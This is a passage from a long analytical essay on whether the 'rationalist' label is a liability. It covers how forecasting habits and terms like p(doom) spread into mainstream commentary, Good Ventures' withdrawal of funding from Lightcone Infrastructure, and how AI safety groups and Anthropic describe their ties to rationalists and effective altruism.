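Sheon Han discovered the rationalist blogs in 2015 and read them for years, but he never went to a meetup or joined LessWrong. In "Rat Traps", his 2024 essay for Asterisk, he writes that in liberal or progressive circles, admitting to reading the blogs can feel like a "social misstep".

Han gives two reasons. The first is rationalists' reputation for being libertarians, which he considers mostly undeserved. In Alexander's 2024 reader survey, only about 20% chose that description, while 35% called themselves liberal and 30% social democratic. The next year's survey also supports him, since only 7.4% of respondents had a favourable view of Donald Trump, according to Astral Codex Ten. The second reason, which Han takes more seriously, is that some self-described members engage respectfully with writers whose ideas he finds insidious, such as Nick Land, a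 philosopher associated with the far right. Anyone can call themselves a rationalist, so the worst members can come to represent everybody.

Han also says that his well-read friends who spent a lot of time online seemed unaware that these blogs existed, so they could hardly think less of him for reading them. The embarrassment must come from people who have heard bad things about rationalists but have not read much of their writing.

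Most of the essay is about the writing, which Han treats as a literary genre that began with promise and declined through imitation. He admired the Sequences for mixing science and the humanities in a way he couldn't find in literary magazines, and he found that the community's book reviews could be more substantial than those in mainstream outlets. Then fans copied the early writers' mannerisms. Alexander, for example, used to open posts with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident he was in what followed. Han thinks this was novel until everyone did it. He has similar complaints about "updating", "Bayesian" and other words that have spread through Silicon Valley.

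He argues that stale language makes true ideas harder to absorb. Nobody notices "Fame can change you", for example, but a classic line that describes celebrity as a mask that eats into the face makes readers consider the same thought afresh. Rationalists who want to persuade outsiders have a particular reason to give up their dialect, because people resist arguments from someone who doesn't talk as they do. Avoiding the word "rationalist" also has a limited effect if the dialect remains, because informed readers can tell where a writer comes from when an essay starts with an epistemic status.

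Han also complains that rationalist bloggers are insular. He says they read the same few books, cite each other, and keep explaining Bayes' theorem when they could be writing about something neglected, such as container logistics. He also found Yudkowsky's recent work long-winded. After finishing a dialogue of about 7,700 words, he saw that the top comment quoted a single paragraph as a summary of most of it. Han thinks the community is turning into a fandom rather than the cult it is often accused of being, with Alexander as a father figure whose approval everyone craves.

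He does not measure the decline, and he may simply be tired of a genre he has followed for nine years. But he exempts Alexander from much of the criticism and attributes part of Slate Star Codex's early success to its style. If he is right, Alexander's audience depends heavily on a talent that few other rationalists have.

### Following an author or hiding an association

Most of Alexander's readers may avoid the rationalist label because they follow a writer and don't want to join a movement. Or they may feel closer to the movement than they admit, and keep quiet because of what other people would think. Subscriber counts are no help in choosing between these explanations, because people can subscribe privately. Public recommendations are more informative, because people who simply like the author have no reason to avoid recommending the blog under their own names, which people hiding the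 association would be unlikely to do.

Many people have recommended the blog. On the day the *Times* article appeared, Crawford (2021) published a beginner's guide to Alexander's posts, after a friend asked for a list of favourites. The guide describes the blog as the eclectic interests of a unique individual, covering psychiatry, philosophy, politics and science. Yglesias, who said he was not fully a rationalist, recommended it to a general audience. Although deBoer rejects the rationalist community's most distinctive belief about the future, he criticised how the *Times* treated Alexander, the community's best-known blogger.

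The letters Alexander received in 2020 show that readers valued his blog for different reasons, some unrelated to the rationalist movement. Medical trainees liked to hear about his experiences in medicine, some couples read the blog together every week, and one woman relied on it to cope after giving birth. Readers in some distant and very poor countries told him that nothing like a rationalist movement existed where they lived, and that they used the blog to keep up with one.

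Besides publishing essays, Astral Codex Ten runs meetups, a grants programme and a book review contest, and it has offered readers local voting guides. In the 2025 survey, about half of the American voters who had a guide for their city said it had changed their vote, and Alexander estimated that this was about 500 people. Readers can take part in all of this without using the word "rationalist", because the blog's name doesn't contain it and Substack lists the blog under Science.

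The evidence that readers hide the association is thinner, but it comes from people describing their own behaviour or feelings. Han felt the awkwardness himself, and the LessWrong user who admired the postrationalists was careful about linking to rationalist writing under their real name. Well-known columnists may be poor evidence against this, because they can be seen reading anything without much risk. None of these sources would capture a junior employee at a progressive charity who reads Alexander every week and never mentions it.

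The blog's audience is larger than the number of self-described rationalists, probably mostly because many readers follow Alexander as an author without identifying as rationalists. In particular circles, some readers also conceal that they are rationalists. The two explanations overlap, because it is much easier to qualify a recommendation than an identity. Yglesias could recommend the blog and say in the same essay what he disagreed with, but someone who says "I'm a rationalist" has to answer for Alexander's arithmetic about protests, Yudkowsky's dialogues, and other people's politeness toward Nick Land.

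Alexander himself is unusually well protected from people who dislike the association. He pointed out in 2022 that a fan can pay him $100 but a hater cannot take any money away, so a thousand fans would earn him $100,000 even if he also had ten million haters. Any writer who lives on subscriptions has this protection, but someone who needs a particular grant or a particular official's time can lose it because one person objects.

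## Rationalist ideas and writers in general commentary

When Matthew Yglesias defended Alexander's blog in 2021, he also mentioned in Slow Boring that he had borrowed "a rationalist idea" by listing specific predictions with a probability for each, so that he could check later how wrong he was. Other rationalist habits and terms have spread to magazines, radio programmes and podcasts whose audiences have mostly never heard of LessWrong, usually without the word "rationalist" attached. Writers may have left the word out because it would put readers off, or because they had no reason to mention it.

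### Yearly predictions

*New Year's Prediction Thread (2014)* opens with a question about how the previous year's predictions had turned out, so LessWrong users were making yearly predictions by the start of 2013. Alexander published his own list each year from 2014 and scored it by calibration. He checked whether about 80% of the predictions he had made with 80% confidence had come true, and did the same for the other confidence levels.

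Scott Alexander's predictions for 2020 were poorly calibrated, according to *2020 Predictions* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Only 14 of the 22 predictions he made with 80% confidence came true (64%), as did 16 of the 19 he made with 90% confidence (84%). He did well only at 70%, where 15 of 21 came true, and concluded that he had been overconfident at almost every other level. With groups this small, two or three unlucky results make a large difference. The list also mixed public events with private ones, such as whether he would do push-ups at least three days a week.

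Rationalists made a public yearly routine of giving forecasts with probabilities and reviewing them later, at a time when professional commentators did not, but they didn't invent either practice. General magazines already looked back at their own forecasts, as Fortune (2018) did in a section on how its predictions for that year had gone. The use of probabilities owes much to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent decades measuring how well experts forecast political events. In early 2021 Astral Codex Ten credited him and traced the interest in forecasting to anger at pundits who had been sure that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

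The routine spread slowly at first. In April 2017 a writer at Econlib (2017), an economics blog, had "just learned" that Alexander scored his own predictions, and greatly admired him for it. The Vox journalists Dylan Matthews, Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel published forecasts with probabilities for 2020. The forecasting site Metaculus copied their list and praised it as a model of "excellent epistemic norms". Alexander knew of no professional journalists who had published such forecasts before. Yglesias followed with 25 predictions for 2021, including a 70% chance that his newsletter would pass 10,000 paying members.

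Alexander was grateful, but he doubted that such lists would expose bad pundits. Someone who picks easy questions will outscore someone who picks hard ones, and if all pundits had to answer the same questions, many would be forecasting outside their expertise. He also thought that much of Yglesias's best work, such as a post on why wealth on paper is a poor guide to who is needy, had little to do with forecasting. Alexander had begun to end posts with the predictions their arguments implied, which tests the arguments more directly.

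Yglesias kept the habit but changed how he explained it. Yglesias (2022), *A look back at my predictions for 2022*, cited the research in Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book on forecasting. Yglesias (2026), *What I got wrong in 2025*, introduced the exercise simply as a way to humble himself. He had given 80% to each of 50 claims, so about 40 should have come true, but only 34 or 35 did. Foreign elections accounted for most of the shortfall, with four right out of ten. Without them he got 30 or 31 right out of 40, close to the expected 32, even though he had predicted Democratic gains in state senate elections that weren't taking place. In the same month, WelcomeStack's *Especially about the future*, in another political newsletter, asked readers for their own predictions and credited Yglesias with the exercise.

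Vox has also continued its annual predictions, publishing its seventh list, *26 things we think will happen in 2026* (2026), but its scoring has become simpler. *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025) counts a forecast as right if it had a probability above 50% and the event happened, or below 50% and it did not. A forecaster therefore gets the same credit for saying 55% as for saying 95%, so the tally can't reveal overconfidence. When the public radio station KQED discussed the 2026 list, the host brought up the forecast that an entirely AI-generated song would top the Billboard charts. Her guest, from Vox, explained the forecast without mentioning its probability. The yearly list has therefore spread more widely than the attention to calibration that made it useful to rationalists.

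People closer to the community still use the name "rationalist". *2026 prediction thread* (2025), on The Motte, a forum that grew out of discussions among Alexander's readers, invited users to continue "the rationalist tradition" of making predictions with confidence ratings.

### P(doom)

"P(doom)" now means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction. The programmer Tim Tyler apparently used the term first, in a 2009 LessWrong comment about the end of the world in general. He wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and one of his guesses was that frightening people is good marketing.

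The term became prominent in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers began to warn about AI. That December, Kevin Roose described it in the *New York Times* as a grim new metric in Silicon Valley. In June 2025, the podcaster Lex Fridman gave his own figure, about 10%, while interviewing Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

People sometimes credit the term "p(doom)" to Yudkowsky, but he dislikes it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post by a user who had made this mistake, reproduces his complaint. He wrote that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates at parties for when advanced AI would arrive, and just as they seemed to be listening, they started trading p(doom) instead. He objected that the risk depends on what people do about it, that two people with the same number may have quite different reasons for it, and that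 most people have no training in calibration. He compared the number's social role to that of an astrological sign, and suggested asking people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

Other users found his question no clearer. One asked whose policy he meant, and another asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. A third thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever estimating it.

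In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, also on LessWrong, King (2024) pointed out that people use the term for many different probabilities. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds a superhuman AI this century, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if they do. Her p(doom) is 20% if she assumes the AI gets built and 10% if she doesn't. King also thought that the term marked its users as members of a subculture and invited derision.

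In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that AI researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. A researcher may use 10% to express great uncertainty, but hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the name "p(doom)" ridiculous and the figure unscientific. She also changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", a small example of how a figure loses its conditions as people repeat it. Two days later Sykes (2026) used the term in the headline of a newsletter about American politics, *What's Your P(Doom) Percentage?* By October the economist and columnist Tim Harford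 considered it "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

These writers connected the term with the people who had just put it in the news. Axios wrote about AI researchers and did not mention rationalists, and Shendruk described p(doom) as a common way of talking in the AI industry. Harford discussed Tetlock, whose work he had recently written about, and a new project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of various sizes. Forecasts of smaller disasters are useful because people can observe whether those disasters happen. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

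Harford's main objection is close to Yudkowsky's. Harford thinks people often make predictions as small talk or to get attention, and that even an accurate number may not help anyone decide what to do. In one example, a maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the demand for computing power but didn't consider whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops. Readers of his column could easily think AI companies invented p(doom), and would not guess that the best-known rationalist had been trying to get rid of it.

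People with no obvious tie to the rationalist community have also adopted a related habit, multiplying a small probability by enormous stakes. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, he wrote, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. In 2021, Yglesias had presented this kind of reasoning as typical of rationalists, and hadn't found it very enlightening. Gowers, who until recently had worried more about climate change than about AI, used the calculation as an ordinary argument, without labeling it.

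### Motte and bailey

Rationalists also popularised terms they had borrowed. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced "motte and bailey" in 2005, in a critique of postmodernist writing, to describe the tactic of making a bold claim, retreating to a modest one if challenged, and returning to the bold one when the critic has gone. In a medieval castle, the bailey was a pleasant courtyard that was hard to defend, and the motte was a mound with a tower to which people retreated under attack. Critics inside the community accuse members of using the tactic with the word "rationalist" itself.

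Alexander explained the idea of the motte and bailey on Slate Star Codex in 2014, and The Motte later took its name from it. The term's entry into general commentary is harder to date than that of p(doom), because no single news event introduced it and columnists who use it have little reason to say where they learned it. It would also be fair for them not to credit rationalists, since Shackel coined the term.

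Sheon Han writes in Asterisk that terms from the rationalist glossary have leaked into Silicon Valley. Many of these terms originated outside rationalism. "Orthogonal" comes from geometry, "Bayesian" from statistics, and "legibility" from James C. Scott. "Ugh field", a subject that someone avoids because thinking about it has become unpleasant, does come from LessWrong. Han still thinks that a blogger who uses "Bayesian" and thanks friends for reading a draft was probably part of the rationalist world.

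### Four public figures

Kelsey Piper has written for a general audience while being publicly known as a rationalist. Yglesias described her as one in 2021 and called Future Perfect, the Vox section she worked for, "rationalist-inspired". Vox preferred to describe the section as inspired by effective altruism. In May 2024 Piper reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised, and the company released former employees from the terms. Piper's known association with rationalists didn't help OpenAI, because she had documents to support her report. In 2025 she moved to The Argument, a new liberal magazine.

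Her case is good evidence that the label doesn't rule out a career in mainstream journalism. It is weaker evidence about how the label affects writers who ask readers to trust their judgement. A leaked contract is equally damaging whoever publishes it, but whether readers believe a forecast about AI depends much more on the forecaster's credibility.

Zvi Mowshowitz is more openly a product of the community. A former professional Magic: The Gathering player, he writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which covers AI news at great length. He also posts his essays on LessWrong and sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality. In September 2025 he put his p(doom) at 70%. He uses much of the community's vocabulary without explaining it, so avoiding the word "rationalist" would do little to hide his background. He probably gains more from the association than Piper does,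 since LessWrong readers are a natural audience for very long posts about AI.

Nate Silver became famous for forecasting American elections. His 2024 book *On the Edge*, a *New York Times* bestseller, introduces rationalists as part of a much larger group he calls "the River". Its members include poker players, venture capitalists, cryptocurrency traders and effective altruists, who all like to think in probabilities and take calculated risks. Silver counts himself among them. He contrasts the River with "the Village", a more cautious and politically progressive elite in journalism, universities and government.

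Grouping rationalists with poker players makes them easier for general readers to understand, because most readers already have some idea of what a poker player does. It also associates rationalists with people of mixed reputation. The book discusses Sam Bankman-Fried at length, who took the River's willingness to gamble to a disastrous extreme, and a reader could conclude that rationalists bet with other people's money. Silver needed to explain who rationalists were, which suggests that his publisher didn't expect the word to mean much to the average buyer.

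Silver put his p(doom) at 5–10% in January 2025, but other commentators still turn to him for politics. When Sykes used p(doom) as a newsletter headline, he opened with politics and quoted Silver on Trump, petrol prices and war with Iran.

Lex Fridman has the largest audience of the four, with more than four million YouTube subscribers. He presents himself as a computer scientist and interviewer, and journalists rarely connect him with the rationalists. But he interviewed Yudkowsky for about three hours in 2023, and he gave his own p(doom) to the head of Google. Viewers could learn much of what rationalists think about AI from his podcast without learning that rationalists have a community they could join.

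Fridman has the weakest tie to the community and the largest audience, but this doesn't show that the label reduces a writer's audience. Far more people want celebrity interviews or election coverage than a weekly digest of AI research. A useful comparison would need two people who cover the same subject in the same format and differ mainly in the label.

### Why the name stayed behind

If the name is a burden, it is absent from general commentary partly because writers who know where an idea came from leave out the source to keep readers from trusting the idea less. Some people do this, such as the LessWrong user who was careful about linking to rationalist writing. Even Tyler Cowen, who has praised the community, found the name irritating and said he would like the community much better if it called itself "the irrationality community".

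Yglesias credited rationalists when explaining his predictions in 2021 and Tetlock in 2022, but this change is weak evidence that he was avoiding association with the rationalists. The 2021 essay was about rationalists, so he naturally mentioned what he had taken from them. The later posts were about his predictions, and Tetlock had done the research on whether practice helps. Yglesias had also already defended the rationalists in public and recommended their best-known blog, which someone afraid of the association would be unlikely to do.

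The other explanation is that commentators seldom trace the history of their habits. If they credit anyone, they credit the nearest source their readers will recognise. WelcomeStack credited Yglesias, not Tetlock, though nobody would suggest that Tetlock's name is a liability. Axios did not credit Tyler for p(doom) either. This explanation fits most of the examples better, including the hostile ones. Shendruk wanted to persuade readers that p(doom) was an absurd basis for public debate. If the word "rationalist" had a bad reputation among her readers, mentioning where p(doom) began would have helped her argument, yet she blamed the AI industry.

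An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could show people the same column about forecasting in three versions, which attribute the method to rationalists, to psychologists, or to nobody. If readers trusted the rationalist version less than both others, the name would be lowering their trust. If they trusted it as much as the version with no attribution, writers would lose nothing by using the name. The researchers would need to test congressional staff and foundation employees separately from the general public, who are less likely to recognise the name.

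Editors' notes on drafts would also be useful. If an editor asked a writer to cut the word "rationalist" from a credit because of how it sounds, that would be direct evidence of a burden. If the editor's reason was that nobody knows what the word means, that would support the other explanation.

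## Funding and self-description among AI safety groups

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest funders of AI safety, explained publicly and at some length why he no longer wanted to fund rationalist projects. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give their money away through a foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures said it had no full-time staff and relied on recommendations from GiveWell and from Open Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

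### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024, Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, told the EA Forum that Good Ventures was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants (Berger, *An update from Good Ventures*). He apologised to the grantees for the surprise. In its own statement, Good Ventures said that it had expanded too quickly and that each new cause took up its leaders' time and energy. It wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that its leaders felt "more bought in" to. It added that the decision was no reflection on the value of the grantees' work, that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and that the foundation was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

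The statement didn't mention rationalists or reputation, and it didn't list the areas. Forum users pieced together a list in the comments. It included research on wild animals, on farmed shrimp and insects, and on "digital minds" (whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration).

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong and Lighthaven. He reported that Lightcone was also excluded from funding. He later said that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for an organisation that did almost any "rationality community building", even if this was a small part of its work, though he admitted that the exact limits were unclear to him.

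Open Philanthropy was already withdrawing from part of Lightcone a year before Good Ventures withdrew from the rest. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did.

### Moskovitz's reasons

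Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna disliked grants that damaged their public reputation or were "weird" in ways that might cause them other problems. Moskovitz at first called this basically right, and added that such grants also caused problems for the EA movement. When readers summarised his position as a fear of bad press, he retracted the remark. He said he had been agreeing with the part about other problems, and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing.

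Moskovitz considered "PR risk" too narrow a description. Energy, attention, political influence and tolerance for stress also mattered, and he had less of these to spare than money. For example, he was anxious about retribution for the couple's national political work that year, but he believed in the work enough to put up with it. He didn't believe in insect welfare work that strongly. The sums were small, but the number of small areas like this kept growing, and each took some of his energy.

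In the EA Forum discussion, Moskovitz also complained that rationalists are the ones who make room for fringe opinions, through their norms of decoupling ideas from their associations, even in spaces where they are guests. This had come to seem to him like a purity test, in which people with extreme opinions were welcome as long as they held at least one view that was both unpopular and true. He could not control which norms effective altruists adopted, only whether to "fuel" them. He no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed.

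Moskovitz had learned in San Francisco that the public would hold him responsible for what his grantees did. Many people there blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he had not voted for Boudin. In 2019 he had funded a group for unrelated work, and the group supported Boudin in later years. A public clarification helped only a little. He had also given up on endowing an independent grantmaker, since critics would trace its choices back to him anyway.

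According to Moskovitz, he first tried to remove only the grants that caused trouble. This failed because he couldn't predict which grants would turn out badly, and he didn't trust Open Philanthropy enough to predict it either. So he cut whole categories, knowing he would lose some good projects. He no longer wanted to answer for the rationalist community, even if funding it seemed likely to do more good than harm.

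Moskovitz thought rationalists would be better off with funders who sincerely shared their norms, and he did not ask other donors to stay away. He thought his own dominance was part of the reason EA had become less attractive to other donors, and he offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called 2024 the start of a major change in direction for Open Philanthropy, which turned to working with other donors as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders had planned.

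### What the decision cost Lightcone

At the end of 2024 Habryka told potential donors that, very roughly, Lightcone could count on a sixth of the funding it had in 2022. Its budget had fallen from $8 million a year to $3 million. Good Ventures caused only part of the loss in funding. Another large funder, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, had collapsed, and Lightcone returned about half of what it had received from the fund and spent another 15% on legal fees. The third large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, was still giving. But Tallinn had helped pay for Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate, and half of his later grants went towards repaying him.

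The 2023 grant, which averaged about $1.5 million a year, gives a better estimate of the funding lost when Good Ventures exited. Even this may be too high, because Open Philanthropy might not have renewed the grant. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote that the exit came before his team had decided whether to continue funding it, and that he wasn't sure what the team would have decided. He did think that LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, and that people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider Lightcone one of their best donation options.

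Individuals made up much of the difference. In 2023 the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone then tried to raise $3 million for 2025, when it had about $200,000 in the bank, and had collected just over $2.1 million when the appeal closed in January. In 2025 it spent $3.1 million more than it earned, and donations almost exactly covered the gap. Of that $3.1 million, $1.7 million went to LessWrong and other projects and $400,000 to Lighthaven, whose rental income nearly covered its running costs. The remaining $1 million was interest on Lighthaven's mortgage, deferred from 2024.

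Habryka said Lightcone needed about $2 million to carry on as before in 2026 and would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* passed the appeal on to the blog's readers in December 2025. By June 2026 the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, barely above the minimum, although donors could also give in other ways. Lightcone stayed open, and by November it had decided the first round of grants on Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors find projects and share the cost of funding them.

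Habryka thinks the damage went beyond Lightcone's budget. In the May 2025 podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka said, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and Habryka is a harsh critic of both organisations who has said that their grants as a whole are bad for the world. But Moskovitz accepted his report that the decision was having a chilling effect on people, and said that he had not intended this and would try to reduce it.

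### The name, the guests and the norms

Moskovitz objected to how the rationalist community treats people with extreme opinions, and to being held responsible for it. He did not complain about the word "rationalist", and nothing he wrote suggests that he would have kept funding Lightcone if it had called itself something else.

The Manifest conference, held shortly before the announcement, probably strengthened an opinion that Moskovitz already held. The 2023 exit grant came before the conference, and so did the change that Habryka noticed. Some forum users later concluded that Moskovitz had broken with rationalists over racism. He did point to a recent forum post as a "frankly stark example" of what he meant, but he didn't say which one. One forum user thought it unfair to blame rationalists for Manifest, since it was hardly more a rationalist event than an EA one.

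Habryka asked Moskovitz to judge Lightcone only by its effect on AI risk, or to let Open Philanthropy do so. Moskovitz replied that he had no time to get to know everyone in the community and had disagreed with the results too often to trust people by default. Ben Pace had written that the label matters less once people can see a person's own character and role. Open Philanthropy's staff knew Lightcone's work well, and many of them, according to Habryka, thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Their familiarity didn't help Lightcone, because Moskovitz, who owned the money, was judging the whole community.

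The association with rationalists therefore cost Lightcone money, and the donor himself gave it as a reason. This is stronger evidence that the association is a liability than the cases of Aaronson, Alexander or the postrationalists, but it is weaker evidence about the name, since the rule would have applied whatever Lightcone called its work. Lightcone might have avoided the rule by giving up community building, but that is much of what it exists to do.

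The rule against funding "rationality community building" mainly hurt the organisations that maintain the rationalist community. Most AI safety researchers with rationalist friends probably lost no funding directly. A researcher who read LessWrong but worked for a group that tests AI models, for example, was not doing community building. Moskovitz also said that AI safety deserved more of his attention than before, and that he would still fund many weird things.

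In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, more right-of-centre AI policy and some research on the long-term future. He did not mention rationalist projects, and two months later Habryka wrote that Coefficient Giving still seemed to have a blacklist that covered Lightcone. If strangeness or lack of time had been the main problem, one would expect LessWrong to become eligible for funding again at about the same time as work on digital minds.

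### How AI safety groups describe themselves

After 2024, an AI safety group that wanted Good Ventures' money had a financial reason to keep its distance from rationalist community building. This doesn't show that groups leave the word "rationalist" out of their self-descriptions for that reason.

Five well-known groups describe themselves by what they do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety works to reduce large-scale risks from AI by doing research and supporting other researchers. METR measures what AI systems can do and whether they could cause a catastrophe. ControlAI campaigns for laws to prevent extinction from superintelligence, and MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Their historical ties to rationalists differ greatly. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,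 which also taught rationality until a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took this over. ControlAI addresses politicians and the public, most of whom have never heard of LessWrong.

These descriptions are weak evidence that the groups avoid the label. A visitor to METR's website wants to know what METR measures, so the first paragraph has little reason to mention what its staff read. The groups would probably describe themselves the same way even if rationalists had an excellent reputation.

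Lightcone Infrastructure is a better test because supporting rationalists is part of its job. When it asked LessWrong's users for money, it called itself the main provider of infrastructure for "the rationality and AI safety communities". On the donation page for its 2026 appeal, it says it runs LessWrong, Lighthaven and other projects "dedicated to making the future of humanity go well". Lightcone Commons is meant for a wider group of donors, and its introduction describes a decade of building "opinionatedly neutral" infrastructure for people who disagree with each other. The introduction names LessWrong and Lighthaven but doesn't describe them as rationalist.

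Lightcone may be avoiding the word "rationalist" because it would put some donors off or because they wouldn't understand it. Leaving it out would not hide the connection from donors who cared, since anyone who looked up LessWrong would find out about the rationalists within a minute.

One of Lightcone's clients distanced itself more explicitly. In October 2025 Lightcone built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report that urges Democrats to move closer to voters' opinions. When Lightcone later described this work to donors, the team behind the report asked it to add a disclaimer saying that they had hired Lightcone only because it could build an excellent website quickly, and that this implied no support for Lightcone's other activities or "philosophical views". A political group might ask any contractor for a disclaimer, but one for a web designer would rarely need to mention philosophical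 views.

People who work on AI safety have said openly that being associated with rationalists could hurt their cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gave Lightcone $10,000 with his wife. In a comment crediting LessWrong with teaching him to think seriously about AI, he also raised the possibility that the site had done more harm than good. He wrote that if what matters most is whether powerful people take AI risk seriously, they may listen more readily to esteemed professors such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio than to "nerdy weirdos like many of us". On balance, he still considered Lightcone one of the best places to give.

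### Anthropic and effective altruism

When reporters ask Anthropic's leaders about their connections, they usually ask about effective altruism (EA) rather than rationalists. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in March 2025 that she was no expert on EA, didn't identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA wasn't a theme of the organisation.

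Both may have described their views accurately. But Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and had joined Anthropic two months before the interview was published. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge. Askell was once married to William MacAskill, one of EA's founders. Effective altruists complained on their forum that the answers were misleading. The complaint seems fair about Amodei, who is entitled to decline the label but probably knew the movement better than almost anyone outside it.

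Her answer is not evidence about the word "rationalist". EA had a more damaging scandal behind it, because Bankman-Fried was both its most famous donor and a large investor in Anthropic. Anthropic has separate ties to rationalists, some of them quite open. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round in 2021. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a LessWrong post explaining another researcher's ideas was a major reason he came to work on them, and Lightcone quotes him in its fundraising appeals.

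### Silence and concealment

Some critics think that AI safety groups leave rationalists out of their self-descriptions to deceive the public. Gyges (2026) makes this charge most harshly in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, claiming that people in the field have spent years distancing it from Yudkowsky and his circle to be taken seriously, and that everyone else in AI safety is in effect a "smokescreen". Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argues that the rationalist community's history matters now that its alumni are asking for the public's trust on AI. Both essays appeared during the attacks on rationalists in the autumn of 2026.

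Much of Gyges's evidence fits poorly with the claim that the movement hid its influence. It includes a magazine essay by Yudkowsky, his appearance in a Netflix documentary, and public posts in which Sam Altman credits him with getting many people interested in advanced AI and helping DeepMind find funding. Gyges concedes that nobody has hidden Yudkowsky's influence and that it is easy to deny only because it "seems so insane". Habryka tells donors that LessWrong's ideas have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He has an incentive to exaggerate this, but a movement that wanted to conceal its influence would be unlikely to use it to raise money.

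Gyges has a stronger case in complaining that people at the centre of the movement call themselves "rationalist adjacent". Someone who has lived, worked and argued with rationalists for ten years tells an outsider very little by using that term.

One defense against the charge of concealment is that an employer has no duty to name its staff's social circle, just as a hospital doesn't list its doctors' churches. Many people at AI safety groups are not rationalists, and a group that used the label would expose all of them to blame for what strangers say at conferences. Answers to the LessWrong census suggest that some would also disagree about whether the label applied to them.

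This answer works well for friendships and reading habits, but it doesn't cover money or shared leadership. Suppose a senator hears the same warning about AI from four groups. If all four depend on one donor and their directors learned the argument on the same forum, she has heard something closer to one opinion than four independent ones. The warning could still be correct, but she should give the agreement less weight. To judge how independent the groups are, she needs a list of each group's funders and board members, which is far more informative than the label "rationalist".

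Leaving the word off a website is also different from playing down a connection when somebody asks. Most visitors don't wonder whether METR's staff read LessWrong, so METR misleads nobody by not bringing it up. A reporter who gets a vague answer about a connection can find the marriages, pledges and investors in an afternoon, and will then have a story about evasion as well. *Deciding to Win* handled the problem better by acknowledging the work with Lightcone and saying what it didn't endorse.

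## Two public warnings by open rationalists in 2025

AI safety groups can leave the word "rationalist" out of their self-descriptions, but this does little for people already known in the field as rationalists. In 2025 two such people helped write prominent warnings about AI. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast published online in April. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September, with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If being known as a rationalist damages a person's credibility, the damage should show in how reviewers and politicians received these two works.

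### A scenario and a flat prediction

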